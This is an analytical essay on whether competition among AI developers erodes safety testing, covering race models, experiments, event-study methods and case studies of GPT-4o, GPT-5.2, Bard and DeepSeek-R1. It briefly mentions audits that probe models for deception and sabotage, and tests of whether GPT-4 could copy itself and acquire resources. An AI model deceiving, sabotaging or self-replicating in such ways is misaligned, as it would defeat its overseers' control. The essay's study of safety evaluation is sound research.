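The assumption that safety trades off against speed is wrong for some kinds of safety. A law firm will not keep paying for a model that invents court cases, so a developer that fixes the fault gains customers. The Armstrong model can include this effect if customers reward each unit of safety with an advantage *b*, so that a team with capability *c* and safety *s* scores *c* − *s* + *bs*. When *b* is 0.5, cutting safety raises a team's score by only half as much, and teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, choose twice as much safety, up to the maximum. When *b* is above 1, safety helps a team win and the race to the bottom disappears.

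*b* is probably high for everyday errors and close to zero for rare catastrophes, which customers cannot observe in advance. This difference would produce the split between kinds of testing that Dafoe's argument implies.

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that the benefits go beyond ordinary reliability. He contends that the pressure to release models has created strong incentives to build better tools for alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. One such tool is Petri, an automated auditor that tests a model in long, realistic scenarios designed to draw out deception, sabotage and other bad behavior. A second model scores the results. Rinehart reports that misalignment scores fell sharply over 2025 even as models became more capable, with progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

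These scores are evidence that models improved on the test, but not that competition caused the improvement. Researchers at all three companies also wanted safer models and had better methods than a year earlier. xAI competes in the same market, but Rinehart calls it "a different story altogether", so competition does not reliably produce the improvement. Developers also use the scores to guide their work, which can make a model better at the test than in ordinary use. Rinehart leaves open whether such tools can keep up with more capable models.

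The other route to higher safety is imitation, the basis of Amodei's "race to the top." Anthropic's safety framework is the usual example, but Meta took 17 months to publish its own, a delay that can span several generations of models. A race to the top also does not constrain companies that choose not to join.

If companies imitate their competitors, records should show a new policy spreading first to the companies that compete most directly with the one that introduced it, and more slowly to the rest. If all of them adopt it just before a legal deadline, regulation is the better explanation. Competition can raise or lower quality in other industries, so there is no strong reason to assume that it either improves or weakens safety practice at AI companies.

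### An experiment with paired players

Experiments can change one condition at a time, which nobody can do with real AI companies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes a race game in which pairs of people recruited online each played a company developing a technology. The game simplifies earlier race models by Han and colleagues, including *To regulate or not* (2019).

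In every round, the two players each chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned the player 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds.

The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game:

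probability of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 90% group who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds would face a 30% chance of a setback after winning.

The researchers recruited 471 people, and 340 completed the experiment. Their main regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. They preregistered two hypotheses in May 2024. They expected people to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict Unsafe choices.

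The data supported neither hypothesis. Unsafe play was almost identical in the 60% and 90% groups, and appetite for risk did not significantly predict behavior. The researchers added the 10% group after early results departed from their model. In simple comparisons, Unsafe play in that group differed significantly from that in both other groups. One figure caption reports less Unsafe play at 10%, but the signs of the test statistics and the regression estimates indicate more, as one would expect.

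The better-known results come from exploratory analyses, which Fernández Domingos and Han devised after seeing their hypotheses fail. The best-supported of these findings is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, though the size of the effect is uncertain. In one of the simpler regressions, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice in the next round by about 2.4. The regression that the researchers had planned in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, gives a smaller estimate that just misses the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057).

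The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe play is weaker, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is barely significant when the regression includes the player's first choice in the game (*p* = 0.048) and not significant without it (*p* = 0.113). In simpler regressions, which assume that a player's position has the same effect whatever both players chose in the previous round, players who were further behind were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe, perhaps because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

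Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations do not isolate the effect of one round on the next. A player's choice may depend on everything that has happened in the game. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would have been a more direct test of the effect of falling behind.

The researchers varied the risk but gave every participant a rival, so the experiment does not show how people would have played without one. Some players might have chosen Unsafe anyway, since it earned more points in every round. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 10%, a player who had no rival and was certain of the 100 points would gain an extra 1.4 points from each Unsafe choice, against an expected loss of about 1.2, so choosing it would be reasonable. With a maximum risk of 60%, the expected loss would be about 7 points. The frequent Unsafe play in the higher-risk groups suggests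 that people were responding to competition, but they may also have misjudged the odds.

A suitable follow-up would randomly assign people to play for the same prize either alone or against one or more rivals. It could also make a setback harm everyone. Shared harm is central to the race models, but players in the July experiment endangered only themselves.

Fernández Domingos and Han report in their review that people in other contest experiments often take greater risks when the contest is closer to winner-takes-all or when they are unlikely to win. This supports part of the race argument, but those experiments rarely use repeated races in which risky choices both speed up progress and build up danger.

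### AI agents in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the game and extended it to as many as five players. Before interpreting the models' choices, they checked whether the models could recall the rules, keep track of the race and calculate payoffs.

The checks showed that models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs. Giving them correct arithmetic or changing the labels for their answers could change their later choices, even though the rules were the same. A model that plays Unsafe may therefore be reacting to the wording of the task rather than to its rival.

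In races with three to five players, Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. Pham and colleagues describe these results as exploratory and do not treat them as the causal effect of adding a competitor. The models' choices between Safe and Unsafe moves are also weak evidence of how a company's managers would treat a real safety test, since the models had no staff, customers or legal duties to consider.

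## Timing changes in safety practice against rival launches

Race models predict that a leading company will cut safety work when a rival nearly catches it. The most direct way to look for this is to compare the dates of changes in safety practice with the dates of rival launches. Launches are so frequent that a change close to one is weak evidence of competitive pressure, so an event study tests whether practice changes more around rival launches than it would have otherwise. Financial economists use this method to measure how share prices respond to news, and it works well there because prices are public and move within minutes. Safety testing is harder to study because companies keep the records private and may take weeks to change their testing.

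### How an event study works

Suppose that a researcher has one company's internal logs and can see how many hours of safety testing it ran each week. (Both the company and its numbers are fictional.) The study has five steps:

1. Choose the events by a rule, and fix the rule before looking at the testing data. It might be "every rival model that takes first place on a named index of capability". A researcher who already knows when testing fell will otherwise be tempted to pick the launches that came just before.
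2. Choose a window around each event, for example the four weeks before the launch week, the launch week itself and the three weeks after it. A short window misses slow responses, such as a rewritten safety framework, and a long one lets in unrelated events.
3. Estimate how much testing the company would have done without the launch. The estimate has to allow for the company's own release schedule, since testing tends to peak before a release and drop after it.
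4. Subtract that estimate from the actual testing for each event, and average the differences.
5. Repeat the calculation on placebo dates, when no rival launched anything.

The researcher finds five rival launches. In the four weeks starting with each launch, testing differs from the estimate by −60, −20, +10, −50 and −30 hours a week. The average is −30, a fall of 7.5% for a company that usually runs about 400 hours a week.

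To see whether chance could produce such a fall, the researcher picks five placebo dates at random, calculates the same average, and repeats this 1,000 times. If 180 of the sets show a fall of 30 hours or more, the result is weak, because testing often drops that much with no launch nearby. If only 10 do, chance is a poor explanation, but the cause could still be something that tends to coincide with rival launches.

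### The regression

With several companies, one regression can replace the third and fourth steps:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + Σₖ βₖDₖᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is the number of hours of safety testing that company *i* ran in week *t*.
- αᵢ is the company effect, the company's usual level of testing. It stops a company that always tests a lot from distorting the result.
- γₜ is the time effect. It captures anything that moved testing at all the companies in week *t*, such as a new law or a better testing tool.
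- Dₖᵢₜ is 1 if week *t* comes *k* weeks after a rival's launch and 0 otherwise. Negative values of *k* are weeks before the launch.
- βₖ is the coefficient for that week, and there is one for each week from four before the launch to three after. The sum skips *k* = −1, so every coefficient measures the difference from the week just before the launch.
- εᵢₜ is whatever the other terms do not explain.

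A real study would add a term for each company's own release schedule.

If rival launches cause companies to test less, the coefficients before the launch should be close to zero, and those from week 0 onward should be negative. If testing was already falling in weeks −4 to −2, something other than the launch may have started the fall.

The time effects can hide companies' responses to a rival's launch. When one company launches a model, all the others face a rival launch in the same week. If they all respond alike, γₜ absorbs the response and the coefficients don't capture it. The only remaining comparison is with the company that launched, whose testing is changing anyway because it has just released a model. A researcher could use one time effect per quarter instead of one per week, but might then mistake the effect of a new law for a response to a launch. The alternative is to measure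 how exposed each company is to each launch, instead of treating them all as equally exposed.

Outsiders also have no weekly logs. At best, they might learn how long each major release was tested, which gives a handful of numbers per company per year. With so little data, the placebo test is more trustworthy than the usual formulas for statistical error, which work best with many companies.

### Companies choose their launch dates

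Event studies are most convincing when the timing of the events is outside the companies' control, but AI companies choose when to launch. One earlier plan may lead to both a short test and a launch near a rival's. For example, a company might decide in January to release a model in mid-May, when many developers will be paying attention, and allow ten days for testing because the model won't be ready before then. A rival might also pick May to get developers' attention. The regression would link the short test to the rival's launch, even though the company would have tested for ten days anyway.

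Causation can also run backward. A company may move its launch forward when it hears that a rival has paused for more safety work, so that it can launch while the rival is delayed. The launch then falls in the middle of the rival's unusually long test, and competition appears to have made the rival more careful.

Studying more launches would not remove either bias. It is better to study changes in planned testing time than the final testing time. Suppose a company's schedule allowed 30 days for testing on the day before managers learned of a rival's launch and 12 days a week later. An earlier plan cannot explain that cut, although the researcher still has to rule out other news from the same week. If the schedule allowed 12 days all along, that launch did not cause the short test. A general expectation of fierce competition might have caused it, but an event study would not detect that.

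### Leaks and announcements

Companies often learn of a launch before it happens. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026 after rumors that it was coming, and Mark Zuckerberg had promised Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 the month before, according to Latent Space's *Muse Spark 1.3 matches GPT-5.6-Sol* (2026).

Early warning of a rival's launch can obscure a company's response in the regression. Suppose a company hears of a launch two weeks ahead and immediately cuts testing by 30 hours a week. Testing is then already 30 hours lower in the baseline week, *k* = −1, so the coefficients after the launch are zero and those for weeks −4 and −3 are +30. Someone who looked only at the weeks after the launch would conclude that the company had not responded.

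Moving the baseline back a few weeks helps if companies always learn of a rival's launch about the same length of time in advance, which is unlikely. Dating each event from the first credible report of the launch is better, but companies may also hear about it privately. Testing that started to fall two weeks before the launch for an unrelated reason would also produce the same pattern of coefficients as advance knowledge. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a dated record of what the company's managers knew.

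### Overlapping events

Epoch AI, a research organization, tracks which model ranks first on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. Its *GPT-4 led in ECI far longer than any other model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. Including that change, the lead changed 17 times through June 2026, and the median leader after GPT-4 lasted about seven weeks.

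The eight-week windows in the example overlap when events are less than eight weeks apart, so at least half of them would run into the next one. Testing in an overlapping week could be a late response to one launch or an early response to another. The regression can separate the two only if every launch has the same effect and the effects add up. That is doubtful, since managers might react little to a second launch in a month or find it much more alarming than the first. Overlap also leaves few quiet weeks to use as placebo dates. The longest quiet stretch is the year GPT-4 led, but OpenAI was just setting up the testing program that a study would measure.

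Some of the 17 changes also involved OpenAI replacing its own model at the top, as when o1 overtook o1-mini in December 2024 and when GPT-5 later overtook o3-pro. Some margins are tiny, such as GPT-5 Pro's 150.48 against GPT-5's 150.00, a difference well within the index's margin of error. Epoch AI warns that it counts any increase as a change at the top. It also warns that its ranking is retrospective, so a model that ranks first today may not have looked like the leader to a rival's managers at the time. An event rule should therefore use scores or reports that were public when the model came out.

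Some launches are too close together for any time window to separate them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day in February 2026 (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI and Anthropic go head-to-head with same-day AI model launches*, 2026). Neither company can have prepared its release in response to the other's public launch, though each may have known the other's launch was coming.

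A crowded release calendar can easily mislead, as the first three days of September 2026 show. On September 1, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, along with a more restricted model, Mythos 5.1, for vetted partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Google and Meta followed with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3. On September 3, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

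An analyst who took Anthropic's launch as the event would find two cases in which a rival's launch appears to have made a company more careful. Meta held back the highest reasoning mode of Muse Spark 1.3 for more safety testing, according to TLDR AI's *Muse Spark 1.3, Gemini 3.8 Flash, intelligence vs cost* (2026). OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), published the same day as Anthropic's launch, that Astra had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability and needed stronger safeguards.

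OpenAI had decided by August 7 to expand testing and slow Astra's development because its own evaluations could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). The extra testing began more than three weeks before the supposed cause on September 1, so it must have had a different cause. Meta's decision may also have come before September 1, but the launch coverage gives no date for it.

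### GPT-4o and Google's developer conference

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, speech and images, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's developer conference, Google I/O, opened. On the morning the conference opened, Palazzolo and Huang wrote in *OpenAI's Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA 'Her'* that OpenAI might have drawn some attention away from Google. Details of the safety testing came out later.

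The Washington Post reported, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Three people told the newspaper that some of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party.

Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*, put the testing period at nine days. Their sources said OpenAI chose the May 13 launch date to draw attention away from a model with similar abilities that it knew Google was about to present. Safety staff asked Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, but this time she said the date could not change.

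OpenAI disputed this account. It told Kahn and colleagues that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates, and that it had followed a deliberate process for GPT-4o. A spokesperson told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests said a week had been enough to complete them but the timing had been "squeezed". But one of Fortune's sources said the testing was not entirely finished or verified by launch day.

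The timing shows only that a short test came just before a rival's event. The evidence that competition was the cause is mostly what the sources said about motive, and Murati's refusal of a kind of request she had granted before. That contrast is a rough counterfactual, since it suggests the safety team might have got more time in another month. The sources were anonymous, though, and the two news organizations may have spoken to some of the same people.

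GPT-4o would also be hard to analyze with a formal event study. It was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety framework, so there was no normal testing time to compare with the week or nine days. The effect would also have come before the event, because OpenAI was acting on what it expected Google to do. The tester told the Post that he had raised the tight timing with company leaders in April. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A window opening four weeks before Google's conference would begin on April 16, which may have been after OpenAI made the relevant decision.

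The testers had also planned to start "the moment we have the model", so the length of the test depended on both when the developers finished and the launch date. If the model was late, competition may still have shortened the test by preventing the company from delaying the launch too.

The missing record is OpenAI's launch calendar, including when it chose May 13 and how much testing time the safety team had requested. If managers moved the launch earlier after learning Google's plans, the testing days lost in that move would be the effect of competition. OpenAI's denial would look much stronger if it had picked mid-May for its own reasons and the model ran late.

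OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) was published on August 8, 87 days after the model's launch. The delay could be the result of a rushed launch or of extra work on the model's voice features, and the date alone is not enough to tell which.

Competitive pressure can reach a company through its investors, without a rival launch. According to one of Fortune's sources, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted to release the reasoning model o1 quickly in September 2024 largely to show potential investors that the company was still ahead of its competitors. If so, competitive pressure hurried the launch, but an event study of rival launches would miss it or treat that month as a quiet period.

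### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

In late 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and Altman responded with a "code red", an internal order to focus on improving ChatGPT. Goldman (2025) reported the order on December 2. The launch dates below come from Epoch AI's data.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| November 13 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 |
| November 18 | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro |
| November 24 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 |
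| December 1 | DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| By December 2 | Altman declares the code red |
| December 11 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |

Based on the dates alone, the code red could have been a response to any of three rivals. Reports from the time name Google as the main reason and also mention Anthropic. These reports are much better evidence of the cause than the gap of about 14 days between Gemini 3 Pro's launch and the code red.

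The order clearly changed OpenAI's commercial priorities. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that the company delayed several projects to put more staff and computing power into ChatGPT. It is less clear that competition changed the release date. Sources told The Verge that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December and moved it forward because of competitors (reposted by Briefly as *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*).

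Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, however, told Kahn that the code red had helped with the release but was not why the model came out that week, and that OpenAI had been building it for many months. Company executives added that some customers had been testing the model for several weeks, which Kahn notes would mean it was finished before the code red.

That rules out the idea that OpenAI built GPT-5.2 in response to the order, but OpenAI could still have launched it earlier than planned because of the order. The code red may also be the wrong event to measure from, because OpenAI could have changed its plans as soon as Gemini 3 Pro appeared, or earlier if it knew the launch was coming. "Several weeks" before December 11 could be before or after Google's launch.

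If The Verge's sources were right and the original plan would have held, OpenAI moved the launch up by at most 20 days, from December 31 to December 11. This could have cut safety testing by up to 20 days, or not at all if the tests were already complete and the model was only waiting for its launch date.

None of these accounts reports that OpenAI shortened or dropped a safety test. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* reports that some employees apparently wanted to postpone the release, but the reason it gives is that they wanted to develop the model further. The customers' trials checked performance, so they do not establish how long OpenAI tested for dangerous capabilities. Simo said that the model had improved on nearly every dimension of safety and that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols.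 Her examples concerned self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. Users and courts notice faults in these areas, and OpenAI was facing lawsuits over them at the time. By Dafoe's argument, companies would improve in these areas even under strong competition.

Altman later concluded that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. A researcher who measured competitive pressure by the users OpenAI lost would have rated Google's launch as fairly mild. Managers had to act before they knew the outcome, so their forecasts from November would be a better measure of the pressure they felt.

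To establish whether the earlier launch reduced safety testing, researchers would need to compare GPT-5.2's safety test plan as it stood before November 18 with a dated list of the tests OpenAI had finished by December 11. If the two matched, the earlier launch did not reduce planned testing. If tests were missing or shorter, researchers would then need to find out who cut them, when, and whether the new launch date was the reason.

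## The ChatGPT launch and DeepSeek-R1 as natural experiments

A natural experiment relies on a rare event that raises competitive pressure for reasons unrelated to the safety plans of the companies under study. Ordinary rival launches are poor test events because they happen every few weeks and companies often time them around one another. Two launches look like good candidates. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Google declared an emergency within weeks. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and a week later the shares of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by 17%. No published study appears to use either launch to estimate an effect on safety practice at a frontier AI company, but there is enough evidence to judge whether such a study could work.

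### What a natural experiment needs

Suppose a researcher measures some safety practice, such as days of testing, before and after a rival's launch. The difference has three parts:

change in practice = effect of the added competitive pressure + effect of other events at the same time + change that was already under way

To isolate the effect of competitive pressure, the researcher needs four things:

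1. **Surprise.** The company must not have seen the launch coming and adjusted early.
2. **An outside cause.** If a company's own caution helped bring the launch about, its safety practice affected competition as well as the other way round.
3. **No other change at the same moment.** Otherwise the launch's effect blends with that of, say, a new law.
4. **A measured baseline.** Several measurements from before the launch show the usual level of the practice and its trend.

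To estimate how a rival's launch affected a company's safety testing, a researcher needs to know the trend before the launch. Suppose a company tested three successive models for 50, 45 and 40 days, and then tested the next one, after a rival's launch, for 30. A researcher who knew only the last two figures would attribute the full 10-day drop to the launch. But testing was already falling by five days per model and would probably have reached 35 anyway, so the launch explains only about five days of the drop.

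### What Google did after ChatGPT

Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" and reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products until a major conference in May. Trust and Safety works to prevent abuse of Google's services, so the reassignment moved some safety staff to work on competing AI products.

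Google's reviews changed too. A January 2023 Times article, republished by the Khaleej Times, describes a company slide presentation about the "Green Lane", a fast track that pushed the employees who check technology for fairness and ethics to approve AI products more quickly. Google also planned to let development teams conduct their own reviews and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. It still gave priority to factual accuracy and safety in its chatbot version of search, but it set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb problems such as hate and toxicity instead of preventing them.

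Bloomberg's account, published in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), comes closest to putting a number on the change. Google scores its products in several categories before release. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her group that products might not need 99% on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, and that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough. Child safety stayed at 100%. Gennai was only suggesting what might be acceptable, however, and Bloomberg doesn't report scores for earlier products or for Bard, the chatbot Google was preparing.

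Google chief executive Sundar Pichai announced Bard on February 6, 2023, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google vs Microsoft (Part 3)*. In March, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told the Times that she removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

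Gennai disputes that version. She told the Times she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks, and that reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed because Bard was an experiment. She told Bloomberg she had passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

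Even by Gennai's account, the label "experiment" took the release decision away from the reviewers. The evidence about motive is unusually direct. In a recording reviewed by the Times, Gennai recalled that Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told executives after ChatGPT's release that getting AI out was "the company priority". Competition very likely contributed to faster and weaker review at Google, but it is hard to estimate how much because the ChatGPT launch doesn't fully meet any of the four conditions.

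### Who was surprised by ChatGPT

ChatGPT's popularity surprised Google, which already had similar technology. According to Grant and Metz, Google had built LaMDA, a chatbot that could rival ChatGPT. The later Times article, republished by Communications Today, reports that Google had announced a similar chatbot, Meena, in 2020 but judged it too risky to release. Five days after ChatGPT's launch, Fortune (2022) argued that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had little to gain from rushing out early projects that could damage trust or reduce its existing revenue, but Google's management reached the opposite conclusion within the month.

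The launch also revealed unexpectedly high demand, which complicates the result. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by the following spring, so the launch had raised the value of winning (*V*) as well as the danger of being slow. Google might have hurried into such a market even without a rival.

Microsoft had much earlier notice. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, saw OpenAI's newest model in the summer of 2022 and pushed every product team to adopt AI. According to the Times, ethicists at Microsoft had raised concerns about its planned chatbot around May of that year. In October, Microsoft moved most members of one of its largest technology ethics teams to other groups. ChatGPT came out on November 30, and Microsoft laid off the rest of the team in March 2023. An analyst who looked only at changes after ChatGPT's launch would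 see the layoffs but miss the larger reorganization.

Competition may still have prompted that reorganization, because Microsoft was preparing to challenge Google in search. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email in March 2023 that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term "just because they got started first". His email is good evidence of how at least one executive saw the race that spring, but weaker evidence of what motivated the reorganization the previous October.

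### What else was changing at Google

Alphabet announced about 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, after a pandemic hiring spree and amid concern about the economy. The responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programs. Alphabet might have made those cuts without ChatGPT. But Pichai told employees that the layoffs would align staff with the company's highest priorities, and AI products were by then among those priorities, so ChatGPT may have influenced which jobs it cut.

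Some of the weakening also predated ChatGPT. Google pushed out the leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, and more than a dozen current and former employees told Bloomberg that this was a turning point. One former employee said that managers had discouraged work on fairness to the point that it affected a performance review. The low morale that reporters found in April 2023 therefore had at least one cause besides ChatGPT.

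### Anthropic, GPT-4 and the first safety frameworks

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* dates the decision to hold back to the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT's launch. Amodei has since said he feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely, NDTV reported.

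If that is right, ChatGPT changed Anthropic's behavior by removing its reason for waiting, because keeping Claude private could no longer prevent a race that had already begun. It is debatable whether this counts as weaker safety practice, since releasing a model only slightly more capable than those already public adds less to a race than releasing one far ahead of them.

The episode also undermines the idea that ChatGPT was an outside event. Had Anthropic released Claude that summer, Google might have had its emergency earlier and over a different product. ChatGPT's impact therefore depended partly on a rival's safety decision. This matters little for a study of Google, but in a study of Anthropic, causation would run in both directions. All these accounts also come from Anthropic and date from after ChatGPT's success, which had made Anthropic's restraint look like a sacrifice.

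OpenAI is a poor subject for this experiment because it chose to launch ChatGPT. Still, its next major model shows that the race started by the launch did not immediately lead to short testing periods everywhere. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and tested it from then on. It released the model in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4* describes six months of work to align the model, partly with lessons from ChatGPT, so the launch also gave OpenAI safety information.

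GPT-4's testing was long but incomplete. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. It found early versions ineffective at this, but had no access to the released version, which was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgment would require tests on the final model. The seven months between the end of GPT-4's training and its release also cannot serve as a baseline for the single week that OpenAI later gave to testing GPT-4o for catastrophic risk, because they included much besides such tests.

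Written promises, meanwhile, became stronger. In March 2023 Anthropic announced that it would commit to building models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI followed with the Preparedness Framework in December. ChatGPT may have helped bring about these promises through politics. Perrigo writes that it alerted regulators to dangers Amodei had worried about for years, and the White House began securing voluntary commitments from companies in July. GPT-4's abilities gave the companies another reason to make such promises. A single estimate of ChatGPT's effect on "safety" would average these new promises with Google's lower bar for products, and so would not accurately describe either change.

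### The missing baseline

No AI company published a regular measure of its safety practice before November 2022. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary. A team that skips a voluntary review leaves no record, so even Google's complete files might not show how often products went unreviewed before ChatGPT. Google never released its earlier chatbot, Meena, so it had no earlier consumer chatbot to compare with Bard. The circulating table of testing weeks before and after ChatGPT can't provide the missing baseline because nobody has traced its numbers to a source.

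Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses, may provide one usable series of data. It had its own review process for customer deals and new products, which the employees named as an exception to the voluntary rule. If Google kept dated records, a researcher could compare how long these reviews took in 2022 and 2023, and how often they stopped a product. The result would apply only to the cloud business, where ChatGPT was probably a smaller threat than it was to search.

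### How surprising DeepSeek-R1 was

By January 2025, the baseline was better because several companies had been publishing system cards and safety frameworks for a year or more. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Goldman (2025) reports in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* that R1 rivaled OpenAI's o1, and that DeepSeek claimed to have built it at far lower cost and with far fewer Nvidia chips.

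Share prices offer a measure of surprise because they already reflect what investors expect. The usual calculation removes the movement of the market as a whole:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement that day

Nvidia's fall, which the Center for AI Safety puts at 17%, was so large that the exact adjustment hardly matters. What the fall measured is less clear, because Nvidia sells chips and investors had just heard that AI might need fewer of them. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, so the market gave no direct measure of the threat to them. Cheaper methods could even have helped both companies, since they could copy whatever DeepSeek had published.

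The fall also came on January 27, after four full days of trading in which anyone could have tried R1. DeepSeek had released V3, R1's base model, in December. Managers at rival companies probably understood the threat before investors did, so a study that dated the shock by the stock market would place some of their early responses in the "before" period.

### What the American companies did next

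Altman responded that Monday night. According to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*, he called R1 impressive and the competition invigorating, and added that "we will pull up some releases". Chief executives rarely say publicly that a rival's launch will change their company's schedule, but Altman did not name the releases or say whether any safety test would be shorter as a result. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed that he meant o3, which OpenAI had unveiled before R1 came out.

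System cards give a rough check on what followed. (Google calls its version a model card.)

| Release in 2025 | Date | When the card appeared |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | January 31 | Same day |
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2 | 23 days later |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24 | Same day |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental version | March 25 | About three weeks later |
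| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | No card; OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |

OpenAI had planned the release of o3-mini before R1 came out, so it was not a reply to R1, despite the timing. On January 17, three days before R1's release, Altman thanked outside researchers for testing o3-mini and said that OpenAI planned to ship it in about two weeks, which it did. OpenAI had not publicly announced a date for deep research, a tool that searches the web and compiles reports, so that is a better candidate for a release that OpenAI brought forward.

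OpenAI's late system card is weak evidence that R1 affected its safety practice. OpenAI had already published GPT-4o's card 87 days late in 2024, before R1. A late card also shows only that disclosure was delayed, since the tests it reports may have been finished on time. Google explained the missing Gemini card by calling the release experimental, much as it had described Bard two years earlier. Anthropic also faced competition from DeepSeek, but it published its card on release day. If R1 put similar pressure on all three companies, something else must explain why their disclosure differed.

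On April 15 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and added a clause about what rivals do. By then, nearly three months had passed since R1, and Google, Anthropic and xAI had all released strong models. OpenAI had also labeled the 2023 version a beta, so some revision was likely even without R1, but R1 could still have prompted the clause. Drafts from before R1's release on January 20 would show whether the clause was already there.

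### What else happened in January 2025

OpenAI gained a new rival when DeepSeek released R1, and its circumstances changed in two other ways by the next day. Donald Trump took office on the day of the release and within hours revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the federal government. The next day, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers that would give OpenAI far more computing power.

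The change of policy is a serious confounder because it reached every American AI company at the same time as R1. Comparing their behavior before and after January 20 would measure the combined effect of both. The two can be separated only by when companies could have anticipated them. Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, so companies could plan for it from the election in November 2024, whereas R1's success surprised most of them. If a company loosened a practice in December, that points to politics, but a change in February could be a response to either event.

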